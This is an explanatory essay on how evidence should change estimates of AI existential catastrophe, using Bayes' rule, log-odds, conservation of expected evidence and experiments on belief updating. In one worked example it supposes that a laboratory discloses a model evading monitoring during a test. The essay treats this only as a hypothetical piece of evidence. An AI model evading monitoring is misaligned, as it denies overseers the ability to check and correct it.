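# How far evidence should move estimates of AI catastrophe

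## How evidence changes a probability, and what its direction leaves open

Many people who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence estimate the probability that it will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. These estimates, informally called P(doom), vary widely. In *How good is humanity at coordination?*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) divided the people working to prevent such catastrophes into two camps of about equal size, one putting the chance at 1–10% and the other at 40–80%. The camps can agree that a piece of news is bad and still disagree about how far it should move anyone's estimate. Bayes' rule, the standard account in probability theory of how evidence should change a belief, can be used to locate that disagreement.

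In a comment on Shlegeris's post, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, estimated the probability that an accident with a particular technology will directly cause human extinction. Knowing nothing else, Shah would start low, because the claim is so specific and because people generally try not to go extinct. He picks 0.1%, which he thinks is high for an average technology but perhaps fair for one as powerful as AI. He then moves to about 10% because of arguments that AI is technically hard to make safe and arguments that humanity will respond badly. On a base-10 logarithmic scale of odds, this is an update of about +2. Someone who also starts at 0.1% but ends at 50% has made an update of about +3, and someone who ends at 90% has made one of about +4. All three agree that the update should be positive and strong.

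Shah admits that he did not reach his own figure by this calculation. He offers it as a reply to people who show him a single example of things going wrong and expect him to change his estimate. He is tempted to ask them, "where do you think the 10% comes from?"

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1/9, 50% to odds of 1, and 90% to odds of 9. Write C for catastrophe and E for a piece of evidence, and P(C | E) for the probability of C given E. Bayes' rule is then

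P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) / P(E)

The same equation holds with "not C" in place of C. Divide the first equation by the second and the awkward term P(E) drops out, which leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

The prior is a person's probability of catastrophe before considering the evidence, and the posterior is her probability afterwards. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if catastrophe is coming divided by its probability if not. The philosopher James Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), treats this ratio as a measure of how much better a hypothesis predicts the data than its negation does.

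Joyce works through an example of a drug test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem*. In a population where 3% of people use heroin, a test correctly flags 95% of users and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 3/97 by 9.5 gives posterior odds of about 0.29, which is a probability of 22.7%. The positive result is strong evidence of heroin use, but the person who tested positive is still probably not a user. Similarly, someone can consistently accept that an argument or an incident is strong evidence for AI catastrophe and still think catastrophe unlikely.

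Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim is the logarithm of its odds, and each independent piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* counts in bits, where a ratio of 2 adds one bit whatever the starting probability. Shah counts in powers of ten, where a ratio of 10 adds 1. His figures are correct. A probability of 0.1% has log-odds of −3.0, 10% has −0.95, 50% has 0 and 90% has +0.95, so moving from 0.1% to 10%, 50% or 90% requires adding 2.05, 3.0 or 3.95. For these three updates, the combined evidence must be about 110, 1,000 or 9,000 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as it is if not.

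Those look like wildly different readings of the world, but small differences can compound into them. Suppose the total case consists of six independent pieces of evidence, each equally strong. The person at 10% then gives each piece a ratio of about 2.2, the person at 50% about 3.2, and the person at 90% about 4.6. Nobody would find a disagreement between 2.2 and 3.2 remarkable if it came up once. (Real pieces of evidence are seldom independent, and several experts who repeat one another add much less than their number suggests.)

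Evidence raises a probability when its likelihood ratio is above 1 and lowers it when the ratio is below 1, but the direction of the change tells us very little about its size. From a prior of 5%, a ratio of 1.01 raises the probability to 5.05%, while a ratio of 1,000 raises it to 98%. Two people who both call a development "evidence for doom" have agreed only that the ratio is above 1.

### Several scales for one update

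It helps to check whether two people updated by different amounts before asking why. Here is how evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 changes four different priors.

| Prior | Posterior | Change in percentage points | Posterior as a multiple of prior | Change in base-10 log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | +0.2 | 3.0 | +0.48 |
| 5% | 13.6% | +8.6 | 2.7 | +0.48 |
| 25% | 50% | +25 | 2.0 | +0.48 |
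| 90% | 96.4% | +6.4 | 1.07 | +0.48 |

In percentage points, the person at 25% moved most and the person at 0.1% barely moved. As a multiple of the starting estimate, the person at 0.1% moved most, since she tripled hers, and the person at 90% moved least. In log-odds they all moved by the same amount, because they all read the evidence in the same way. For a likelihood ratio of 3, the change in percentage points is largest at a prior of about 37%, where it is 27 points, and shrinks towards both ends. People with middling estimates will therefore seem easily swayed, and people with extreme ones stubborn, even when they all agree about the evidence.

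In a medical example from Joyce, whether a fever is stronger evidence for Lyme disease or for influenza depends on the scale used. Among patients with a headache, muscle aches and fatigue, about 3% have Lyme disease and about 27% have influenza. A fever raises the probability of Lyme disease to about 13% and of influenza to about 89%. The probability of Lyme disease rises by a larger multiple (4.2 against 3.3), but the probability of influenza rises by far more percentage points (62 against 10). The likelihood ratio, worked out from Joyce's figures, is also higher for influenza (about 21 against 5), because patients without influenza hardly ever have a fever.

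As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, however, the different measures always agree about which of two pieces of evidence supports a given hypothesis more, as long as they are applied to one person's probabilities. Someone who wants to know whether a laboratory accident should worry her more than a researcher's resignation can therefore use any of the measures. They can disagree when she compares her update with somebody else's, or compares the effect of evidence on the probability of extinction with its effect on the probability of some other outcome.

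Suppose a paper moves one person's estimate of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% and another's from 25% to 50%. The first estimate rose tenfold while the second only doubled, but the second rose 25 percentage points and the first less than one. Both descriptions are correct, and the two people may not even disagree about the paper. Log-odds are better for measuring the strength of evidence, because the same evidence shifts them by the same amount whatever the prior. On that scale, the first person updated about twice as far as the second (1.0 against 0.48, using base-10 logs). Many people find it odd that, on the same scale, going from 0.01% to 1% takes slightly more evidence than going from 10% to 90%. Percentage points usually matter more for deciding what to do, because the expected harm from a catastrophe is its probability times the harm it would cause, and this increases less when the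 probability rises from 0.1% to 1% than when it rises from 25% to 50%.

The choice of scale can also change someone's final number. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines its writer's own estimate of 42.22% with 0.88%, the median that a panel of superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments) gave for an AI catastrophe by 2050. The post gives the superforecasters a weight of 60% and takes a weighted average of the probabilities, which yields 17.42%. Applying the same weights to log-odds yields about 5%, less than a third as much, and the evidence doesn't determine which scale to use. The post concedes that the weight is largely arbitrary and that it could have used a logarithmic adjustment instead.

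### Four things that can differ between two people

Two people who use the same scale and hear the same news can still end up with very different estimates. They may have started with different priors, disagreed about how probable the news was if catastrophe is coming, disagreed about how probable it was if not, or already accounted for different amounts of the news.

A difference in priors is easy to mistake for a disagreement about the evidence. If two people agree that a piece of evidence is very strong, with a likelihood ratio of 20, the one who began at 1% ends at 17% and the one who began at 50% ends at 95%. Someone who hears only the final numbers would guess that one of them took the evidence seriously and the other dismissed it. Arguing about the evidence will not bring their estimates together, because they already agree on how strong it is.

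Most of what people call a prior, though, comes from earlier evidence and a general picture of how the world works. In another comment under Shlegeris's post, Shah assumed for the sake of argument Shlegeris's view that the relevant kind of coordination is hard, that humanity has basically never managed it, and that the lack of accidents so far is luck. On those assumptions, Shah thought he might be at 30%. In log-odds, the step from 10% to 30% covers about three-fifths of the distance from 10% to 50%. Shah flagged the number as offhand, but it fits his diagnosis that he and Shlegeris would largely agree about AI if they agreed about which model of the world to hold.

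How far evidence should move an estimate depends on whether the estimate already accounts for it. Textbook examples understate this because the patient's test result is always unexpected. In Shlegeris's post, an imagined opponent from the optimistic camp grants that he would update if covid turned out to be an accidental release from a bioweapons laboratory. Shlegeris argues that one more release should change nothing, because everyone already knows that accidental releases from state bioweapons programmes have killed thousands of people. Shah sided with the opponent. The absence of really bad failures so far suggests to him that some filter prevents them, even if nobody can name it, and a laboratory origin for covid would show that the filter is weaker than he had supposed. Because Shah still regards the filter's strength as an open question, he would update on news that Shlegeris thinks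 his estimate already reflects.

Bayes' rule limits how far expected news can raise a probability. If E is the news and C is catastrophe, P(E | C) cannot exceed 1, so learning E can multiply the probability of catastrophe by at most 1/P(E). Someone who thought the news 80% likely cannot raise her estimate by more than a quarter, however frightening the news is. She has already done most of her updating, as she should, because today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, a rule called conservation of expected evidence. A friend who gave the same news a 5% chance can multiply his estimate by as much as 20. The two can therefore update by very different amounts without his overreacting or her being complacent.

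For a similar reason, a change in someone's published estimate is a poor measure of how strong the new evidence was. The forum post with the 17.42% figure reports a rise from 3.38% a year earlier, which is a factor of six in odds. Over the same year, the probability from the underlying chain of reasoning rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%, a factor of about 1.2 in odds. With the earlier discount for bias and outside opinion, the headline figure would have risen only to roughly 4.1%. The rest of the rise came from a change of method, as the post explains. A reader who saw only the two headline figures would conclude that the year had produced much stronger evidence of danger than it had.

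### The probability of the news if all goes well

The likelihood ratio divides the probability of the evidence if catastrophe is coming by its probability if everything turns out fine, and people usually argue about the first probability. Suppose a laboratory discloses that one of its models evaded monitoring during a test. Two people both start with a 10% estimate of catastrophe, and both think that if catastrophe is coming, such a disclosure was 90% likely by now. But one thinks it was 80% likely even if everything turns out fine, because careful laboratories look for such faults, find plenty and report them. The other thinks it was only 9% likely in that case, because in worlds that turn out fine, safety methods mostly work before anyone has to disclose anything.

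For the first person, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.80, or about 1.1, which raises the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 11%. For the second, it is 0.90/0.09, or exactly 10, which raises the probability from 10% to 53%. They disagree only about how likely the news would be if catastrophe were not coming, so discussing how well the incident fits a story of AI takeover would not address their disagreement.

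The lower term matters so much to claims of strong evidence because the upper term cannot go above 1. Raising the upper term from 90% to certainty strengthens the evidence by only a ninth, while shrinking the lower term can strengthen it without limit. A ratio of 10 requires that the evidence had at most a 10% chance of turning up in a world without catastrophe. Getting the whole of Shah's +3 from one piece of evidence takes a ratio of 1,000, which requires that chance to be at most 0.1%.

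All this assumes that both people accept the report as true, but often they don't. Shlegeris's imagined opponent dismisses stories of nuclear recklessness because he does not trust the book they come from. To an outsider, such a dispute about a source's honesty can look just like a dispute about risk. Joyce gives the rule for these cases, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out. A person who becomes only 70% sure of E should average the probability she would hold if E were true and the one she would hold if it were false, with weights of 70% and 30%. The second person above would be at 53% if sure of the disclosure and at about 1% if sure that it never happened, so at 70% confidence she should be near 37%.

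Using figures such as 80% or 9% requires some way to estimate them. For the drug test, a laboratory tests people known not to use heroin and counts the false positives. According to Joyce, people with different priors can still agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data if an objective probability exists, if the frequency of such events under the hypothesis is available, or if the hypothesis logically entails the data. The statistician Richard Royall, whom Joyce quotes, wanted scientists to measure evidence by likelihood ratios alone, because he considered priors personal and likelihoods better known and more objective. His approach is attractive for drug tests, but none of Joyce's conditions holds for AI catastrophe, where the likelihoods are about as personal as the priors.

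The lower term is worse off than the upper one because "no catastrophe" is a crowd of different futures. Progress might stall. Systems might become very capable and turn out easy to control, or hard to control but slow enough for people to correct them. Governments might halt development. The probability of the news given no catastrophe is an average over all of these, each weighted by how likely it is if catastrophe does not come:

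P(E | not C) = Σ P(future i | not C) × P(E | future i)

A simple example with two groups of good futures reproduces the disagreement above. In the "repair" futures, developers keep finding and fixing faults in capable systems, and a disclosure of the kind described is 95% likely. In the others it is 5% likely. Someone who thinks five-sixths of the good futures are repair futures would put the overall chance of such a disclosure in a good future at 80%, while someone who thinks about 4% are would put it at about 9%. These two people can agree completely on what each future would look like and still disagree about how catastrophe would usually be avoided. People debating how catastrophe would happen can easily miss that question.

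Dropping unlikely futures from the sum can distort the posterior. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, examine when it is legitimate to leave out implausible alternatives. If the second person rounds her 4% for repair futures down to zero, the lower term falls from 9% to 5%, the likelihood ratio rises from 10 to 18, and her posterior rises from 53% to 67%. Although she thought repair futures unlikely, they made up nearly half of the average because the news was much more likely in them than in the other alternatives.

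The sum includes futures that nobody has thought of. The statistician George Barnard raised this problem in an exchange with Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics. *G.A. Barnard: The Bayesian "catch-all" factor* (2014) reprints the exchange, which was first published in 1962. Barnard pointed out that probabilities must add up to one over all the hypotheses that might explain the data, and that no list of hypotheses is complete. Savage answered that one can always complete the list with a catch-all "something else", and that in principle a person has probabilities given "something else" as well. That may be true in principle, but it is hard to see how anyone would estimate the chance that a laboratory discloses a fault, given a future that no one has described.

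Another response is to allow more than one probability. Wenmackers, a philosopher of science, describes a version of Bayesianism that gives the catch-all a set of probabilities instead of a single value. When somebody proposes a new theory, it splits off from the catch-all, and the older theories keep their probabilities relative to one another. Evidence known for years can then support the new theory once it has been proposed. In the laboratory disclosure example, a person who can say only that the lower term is between 9% and 80% should report a posterior between 11% and 53%. That range accurately reflects the person's uncertainty, but it is of little use beyond identifying the quantity that needs work. Under this approach, a new and detailed account of how AI might go well can also change the weight of old incidents, even without a new incident.

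### Which catastrophe, and by when

Two people who disagree about a likelihood sometimes have different hypotheses in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* states that "different likelihoods implies different theories". If two scientists have spelled out all their background assumptions and still give the same evidence very different probabilities under what they call the same theory, they are using the same name for different theories.

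"Doom" can mean only human extinction, or, as the forum post notes, it can also include outcomes that make human life permanently much worse, such as a stable dictatorship like the one in *1984*. The broader event is always at least as probable as the narrower one, so the same person may truthfully give two quite different probabilities, depending on the definition. The definition can also change how strong a piece of evidence is, and even whether it raises or lowers the probability.

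Suppose someone gives 5% to extinction, 15% to permanent dictatorship and 80% to neither. She then learns that a major government has put AI in charge of monitoring its citizens, which she thinks was 60% likely if dictatorship is coming and 20% likely otherwise. If "doom" covers both bad outcomes, the likelihood ratio is 2.5 and her probability of doom rises from 20% to 38%. If it covers only extinction, the ratio is about 0.76 and her probability falls from 5% to 3.8%, because the news makes dictatorship more likely, and people survive in that outcome. Two people with exactly her beliefs could therefore disagree about whether the news was alarming or mildly reassuring, only because they define "doom" differently.

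Estimates are also hard to compare when they cover different periods. The superforecasters in the forum post's survey gave a median probability of 0.1% for a catastrophe by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100, a 24-fold difference between the first and last dates. The survey also defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, which is more probable than extinction because it is a weaker condition. If someone quotes the 2030 figure against another person's undated P(doom), both figures could be right.

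How far an estimate moves can also depend on the date it covers. Suppose a person gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 4% chance by 2035, then becomes convinced that powerful AI will arrive sooner than she thought but will be no more dangerous when it does. Her 2035 estimate might double to 8% while her 2100 estimate stays at 20%. She could then truthfully say either that the news doubled her estimate of AI risk or that it didn't change it, depending on which date she meant.

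## How far beliefs should move, and how far they move in experiments

A person who gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance today will probably give it some other chance in five years. She cannot know what the later number will be, but her present one limits what she can coherently expect. The limit comes from the rule of conservation of expected evidence, which takes one line to derive. Suppose she is about to learn whether E is true. Catastrophe can come with E or without it, so

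P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(not E) × P(C | not E)

The right-hand side is the average of her two possible later estimates, each weighted by how likely she thinks she is to reach it. If the news has a hundred possible outcomes, the sum has more terms. Over a decade of news the same step repeats many times, so the rule also applies to the estimate she will hold in ten years.

It follows that nobody can coherently expect to become much more worried. Suppose someone gives probability q to one day holding an estimate of x or higher. Those cases alone add at least q × x to the average of her possible future estimates, and the other cases cannot add less than zero. Since that average must equal her present estimate, q can be at most her present estimate divided by x. Someone at 0.1%, about where some sceptical forecasters stand, can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%. This limit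 applies no matter when she might reach 1%, because she could stop following the news on the day she first does, and the average of her estimates at the point of stopping must still be 0.1%.

She can reach the 10% limit only if her estimate falls to exactly zero in every other case. If the most reassuring news she can imagine would only lower it to 0.05%, the limit drops to about 5%. By the same arithmetic, a pessimist at 99% can give at most a 10% chance to ever falling to 90% or lower.

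Someone can know which way she will probably update without breaking the rule, though people sometimes misstate it as a ban on knowing this. If she is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper, she should be 99% sure that her confidence will rise. A 99% chance of a one-point rise and a 1% chance of a 99-point fall give an expected change of zero.

### Expecting to be more worried

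The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to AI in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had noticed that whenever a laboratory released a much better model, many people started to worry. That makes sense for anyone the model surprised. But Carlsmith had expected models to improve quickly, and his worry still rose when he used a better one. He thinks this was probably a mistake, because if he could foresee that a stronger model would leave him more worried on average, he should have been more worried already.

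In his example, a person is 80% confident that GPT-6, then years away, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. It is reasonable for her to think that her estimate will probably rise to 50%.

If she consults her feelings while GPT-6 is still an abstraction, she might guess that a scary-smart GPT-6 would put her estimate at only 20%, which makes her overall estimate 18%. When the model arrives and is as capable as she expected, her estimate jumps to 50%. But she had given this outcome an 80% chance, so it could have raised her estimate from 18% to 22.5% at most. Either she is overreacting now or her earlier estimate was too low.

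Carlsmith thinks his 2021 estimate was too low. He had put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would build the relevant kind of advanced, agentic AI by then at 65%. These figures imply that he would put the risk at only about 8% once he saw such systems exist. But when he imagined actually facing machines that surpass people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest. If he had expected to put the risk at 20%, for example, his 2021 estimate should have been 13% (65% of 20%). He more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it.

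The argument has more force against very low estimates. Carlsmith uses the example of David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of AI risk, who had given an estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million. A person with that estimate can assign at most a one in 50,000 chance to its ever reaching 1%. If she also thought GPT-6 would more likely than not be very impressive, then seeing an impressive GPT-6 should leave her estimate below 0.00004%. If she suspects that a good demonstration might bring her to 1%, then 0.00002% is not really her estimate.

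One reason someone who expects to be more worried later might not become more worried now is distrust of her later self. A person with a phobia of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once she is on the plane. She should not raise it in advance, because she has no reason to think that boarding teaches her anything about aircraft. Carlsmith admits that whether fear of AI resembles the phobia is a judgement call. He sides with his future self, who will have seen more, and he also wants to count it as evidence if he finds a highly capable system less alarming than he expected. I find no general rule in the essay for telling when a later self's fear is like the phobia and when it reflects evidence, and there may not be one.

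The other obstacle is that nobody has a full set of probabilities for her own future estimates. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed to say how likely it is that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40. Under the rule, she should have given that change at most a one in ten billion chance, but she has learned nothing astonishing in the meantime and was only making up numbers. Carlsmith thinks AI risk is a much better subject for probabilities than potatoes are, but he draws a similar lesson about consistency. Someone who said 0.1% last year and finds good reasons for 10% today should say 10% and admit the mistake, rather than lower the new number to make the old one look better.

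### When a later rise is no mistake

Sceptics should usually expect to become less worried. If the danger is unlikely, most future evidence will probably count against it, so a sceptic whose worry keeps rising should suspect that something is wrong. Carlsmith also gives exceptions, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace.

In one example, a passenger on a boat heading down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. She knows that if there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her probability of dying is 8%. She thinks there is an 80% chance that she will pass the mile mark without seeing a sign, which would raise her estimate to 10%. So even if she reasons correctly, she will probably become more worried about dying, although she will probably survive.

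Many moderate views of AI have this structure. A person may think that very capable AI is likely, that it carries a small risk, and that little evidence about the size of the risk will appear before the AI does. Each year of continued progress makes it less likely that the dangerous technology never arrives, so her estimate of the risk should rise, but it cannot rise far. In the river example, the absence of a sign justifies a rise of two points. With Carlsmith's 2021 figures, the arrival of advanced AI justifies a rise from 5% to 7.7%. Someone whose estimate goes from 5% to 50% over the same period needs further evidence that surprised her, or else must concede that the 5% was wrong.

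The opposite pattern is also coherent. If catastrophe could strike without warning in any year until 2050 but not afterwards, each year without one should lower the estimate a little, until either the danger passes or catastrophe strikes and the estimate jumps to 100%.

### A budget for changes of mind

Conservation of expected evidence restricts the average of a person's later estimates, and a related result restricts how much she can expect her estimates to move along the way. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define the movement of a belief as the sum of its squared changes, and the uncertainty of a belief p as p(1−p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They prove that for anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

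The proof is short. Let p be today's belief and p′ tomorrow's, and write E[…] for an average over what might happen. Since E[p′] = p, the expected squared change is

E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p²

The expected fall in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p + E[p′²] = E[p′²] − p²

The expected movement and the expected reduction in uncertainty are equal at every step, so their totals over many steps are equal too. If the person eventually learns the truth, her uncertainty falls to zero, so the total movement she should expect is p(1−p), where p is her starting belief.

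Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and a belief about getting two heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to zero, and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

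Squaring matters here because it makes large changes expensive. One ten-point move uses up as much of the budget as a hundred one-point moves.

In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa applies the same mathematics to a belief that starts at 50% and moves up or down one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. He says this takes about 2,500 moves. The budget gives the same figure. It is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and each one-point move uses 0.01², or 0.0001, so there is enough for 2,500 moves. If all the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is nearly five moves a week.

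| Starting estimate | Expected total movement, p(1−p) | Equivalent number of one-point moves | Per year, if settled in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2,500 | 250 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 1,600 | 160 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 99 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.000999 | 10 | 1 |

Someone at 20% should expect nearly as much movement as someone at 50%, but someone at 0.1% should expect hardly any. The average in the bottom row also combines very uneven outcomes. A belief at 0.1% cannot fall by a full point, so suppose it first goes either to zero, with a probability of 90%, or to 1%, with a probability of 10%, and then moves in one-point steps. Nine times in ten, it never makes a one-point move. In the remaining case it makes 99 on average, though half of those paths end after the first one. So a sceptic whose estimate has not changed in years may be behaving as she should, but the same lack of movement in someone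 at 50% needs an explanation.

### Why the moves are fewer and larger

Kwa expected the real number of revisions to be smaller than 2,500, because a few events provide much of the evidence. He suggested that an ideal market price for AI doom would move by a percentage point in perhaps half of all weeks, though several commenters objected even to this.

One of them, Lawrence, gave an extreme counterexample in which there is a 50% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years, with no risk afterwards and no warning beforehand. In each week without catastrophe, the estimate falls by between 0.05 and 0.2 percentage points. It moves by more than one point only if catastrophe strikes, so the expected number of such moves in ten years is one half. The expected movement is still 0.25, but nearly all of it comes from the single jump that occurs if catastrophe strikes.

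Evidence about AI probably lies between these two pictures. Much of it arrives in lumps, when a laboratory releases a model, an incident comes to light or a safety method fails, and most of the news in between is close to irrelevant. The number of small moves depends on how much of the budget the lumps use. If ten-point jumps use half of it, a belief starting at 50% should make 12 or 13 such jumps and 1,250 one-point moves, which is more than two a week over ten years. If the jumps use 95%, about 125 one-point moves remain, or one a month. Kwa's qualitative claim therefore holds when a fair amount of the evidence arrives in lumps, though not when as much does as in Lawrence's example.

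People also revise their estimates less often than their evidence changes, because they think about the number only occasionally. Kwa and Lawrence agreed that nobody should aim for a quota of weekly updates, and that it is better to think about the problem directly. The 2,500 figure also assumes that the question will be settled within the period. If a person starts at 50% and expects her remaining uncertainty after ten years to average 0.20, she should expect a total movement of only 0.05, or 500 one-point moves.

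The budget can also expose people who move too much. For a belief that starts at 50% and eventually settles, Augenblick and Rabin show that total movement should exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.3. Someone whose P(doom) swings between 40% and 60% every week uses 0.04 with each swing and passes 2.07 after about a year. She may have a good reason for every swing, but it would be a remarkable year. (Carlsmith reports swings of this general kind in himself. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so that the number depends on which part it is.)

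Too little movement is much harder to detect from one person's record. For example, if a politician will win unless he blunders, and he never does, a rational observer's confidence that he will win rises from 50% to 100% in steps too small to notice.

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters had practice and feedback, but their estimates still moved about 20% more, on average, than their gains in certainty could justify. Careless reporting could also produce extra movement, but it would explain this much only if a forecaster who believed 50% gave answers scattered over a range nearly 50 points wide.

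### How people size an update when the ratio is known

To tell whether someone has overreacted to a piece of evidence, an experimenter needs to know how strong the evidence was. Psychologists in the 1960s controlled its strength by using bags of poker chips. In a well-known example from Ward Edwards's *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968), one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, replacing each one, and eight are red. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the bag is the mostly red one by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The combined likelihood ratio is therefore (7/3)⁴, or about 30, which makes the probability that the bag is mostly red 97%. People typically say between 70% and 80%. On the log-odds scale, they move between a quarter and two-fifths as far as they should,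 which Edwards called conservatism.

For decades, most such experiments supported his conclusion, but nearly all of them used strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) point out that a survey of the field covered about 500 experimental treatments in 21 papers, and that the evidence favoured the right answer by at least 60 to 40 in every comparable treatment.

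They filled the gap with an experiment that used two decks of cards, one with more diamonds than spades and the other with the proportions reversed. A computer chose a deck at random and showed one card from it, and 500 people recruited online estimated the probability that it came from each deck. The experiment tested 16 strengths of evidence, with likelihood ratios ranging from 1.02, when the decks were split almost evenly, to about 20. When a deck's majority suit made up more than two-thirds of its cards, people changed their estimates too little, as Edwards would have predicted. When it made up less than 60%, they changed them too much, and they treated the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was.

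In the working paper, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) fitted a curve to these answers. If S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people behaved on average as if that logarithm were 0.88 × S^0.76. The curve matches the correct value at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, where the majority suit makes up 64% of the deck. It implies that people treat a ratio of 20 as about 7.6 and a ratio of 10 as about 5, but a ratio of 1.1 as 1.16.

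An error of that size on weak evidence seems small, but it compounds when repeated. Ten independent items with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each should together multiply someone's odds by 2.6, taking her from 10% to 22%. If she misreads each item as it arrives, by the amount the curve gives, she multiplies her odds by 4.4 and ends at 33%. If the same evidence came as one item, she would end at 21% according to the curve. On these figures, someone who follows the news daily could end up with a much higher estimate than someone who reads a good summary at the end of the year, even though both received the same evidence.

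That calculation assumes she takes the items one at a time. People make a different mistake when they see many observations together. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, from its weight, meaning how much of it there is. They asked people about a spun coin biased 3 to 2 towards one side, without saying which. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins are equally good evidence that the bias favours heads, because in both cases heads lead by five. The likelihood ratio is 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and the correct probability is 88%. People were much more confident after five out of five, because they attended to the proportion and neglected the sample size. Augenblick and colleagues found the same neglect when they showed people three cards at once. When they sold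 cards, people bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

People also often give too much weight to evidence that shares a source. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann had people estimate an unknown number from four independent signals. Some participants saw the four signals directly. Others saw the first signal and three reports, each of which averaged the first signal with one of the others. If the first signal is 200 and the others are all 100, the right estimate is 125. Someone who averages the numbers shown (200, 150, 150 and 150) gets 162.5, because this gives the first signal a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. Participants had enough information to correct for the overlap, and some did, but many gave the repeated signal too much weight. Enke and Zimmermann found that the main difficulty was noticing the problem, since drawing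 people's attention to the underlying signals improved their answers a great deal.

### When nobody supplies the ratio

People can't calculate the strength of AI news as they can when a card is drawn from a known deck. Augenblick and colleagues designed their theory for people in roughly this position, who can tell which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. A sensible person who knows that her estimate of the strength is unreliable will adjust it towards the strength she considers typical. She will then overrate weak evidence and underrate strong evidence, even though she is making reasonable use of what she knows.

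In one test, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game unfolded. They weren't told how strong the evidence was, but an independent statistical model provided a benchmark. The fans changed their estimates too much after a basket that took the lead in the first quarter, when it is weak evidence of who will win, and too little after one in the fourth quarter, when it is strong evidence. Betting prices from about 260,000 sporting events showed the same pattern, as did roughly 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off, though in the options market this stopped in the last two weeks. The error evidently persists even when people have experience and real money at stake.

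The closest thing to such a study on AI catastrophe has no benchmark. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question gave no date, and respondents were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

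Of about 180 people present, 89 could be matched across both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and their mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their answer, none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their answer and none raised it.

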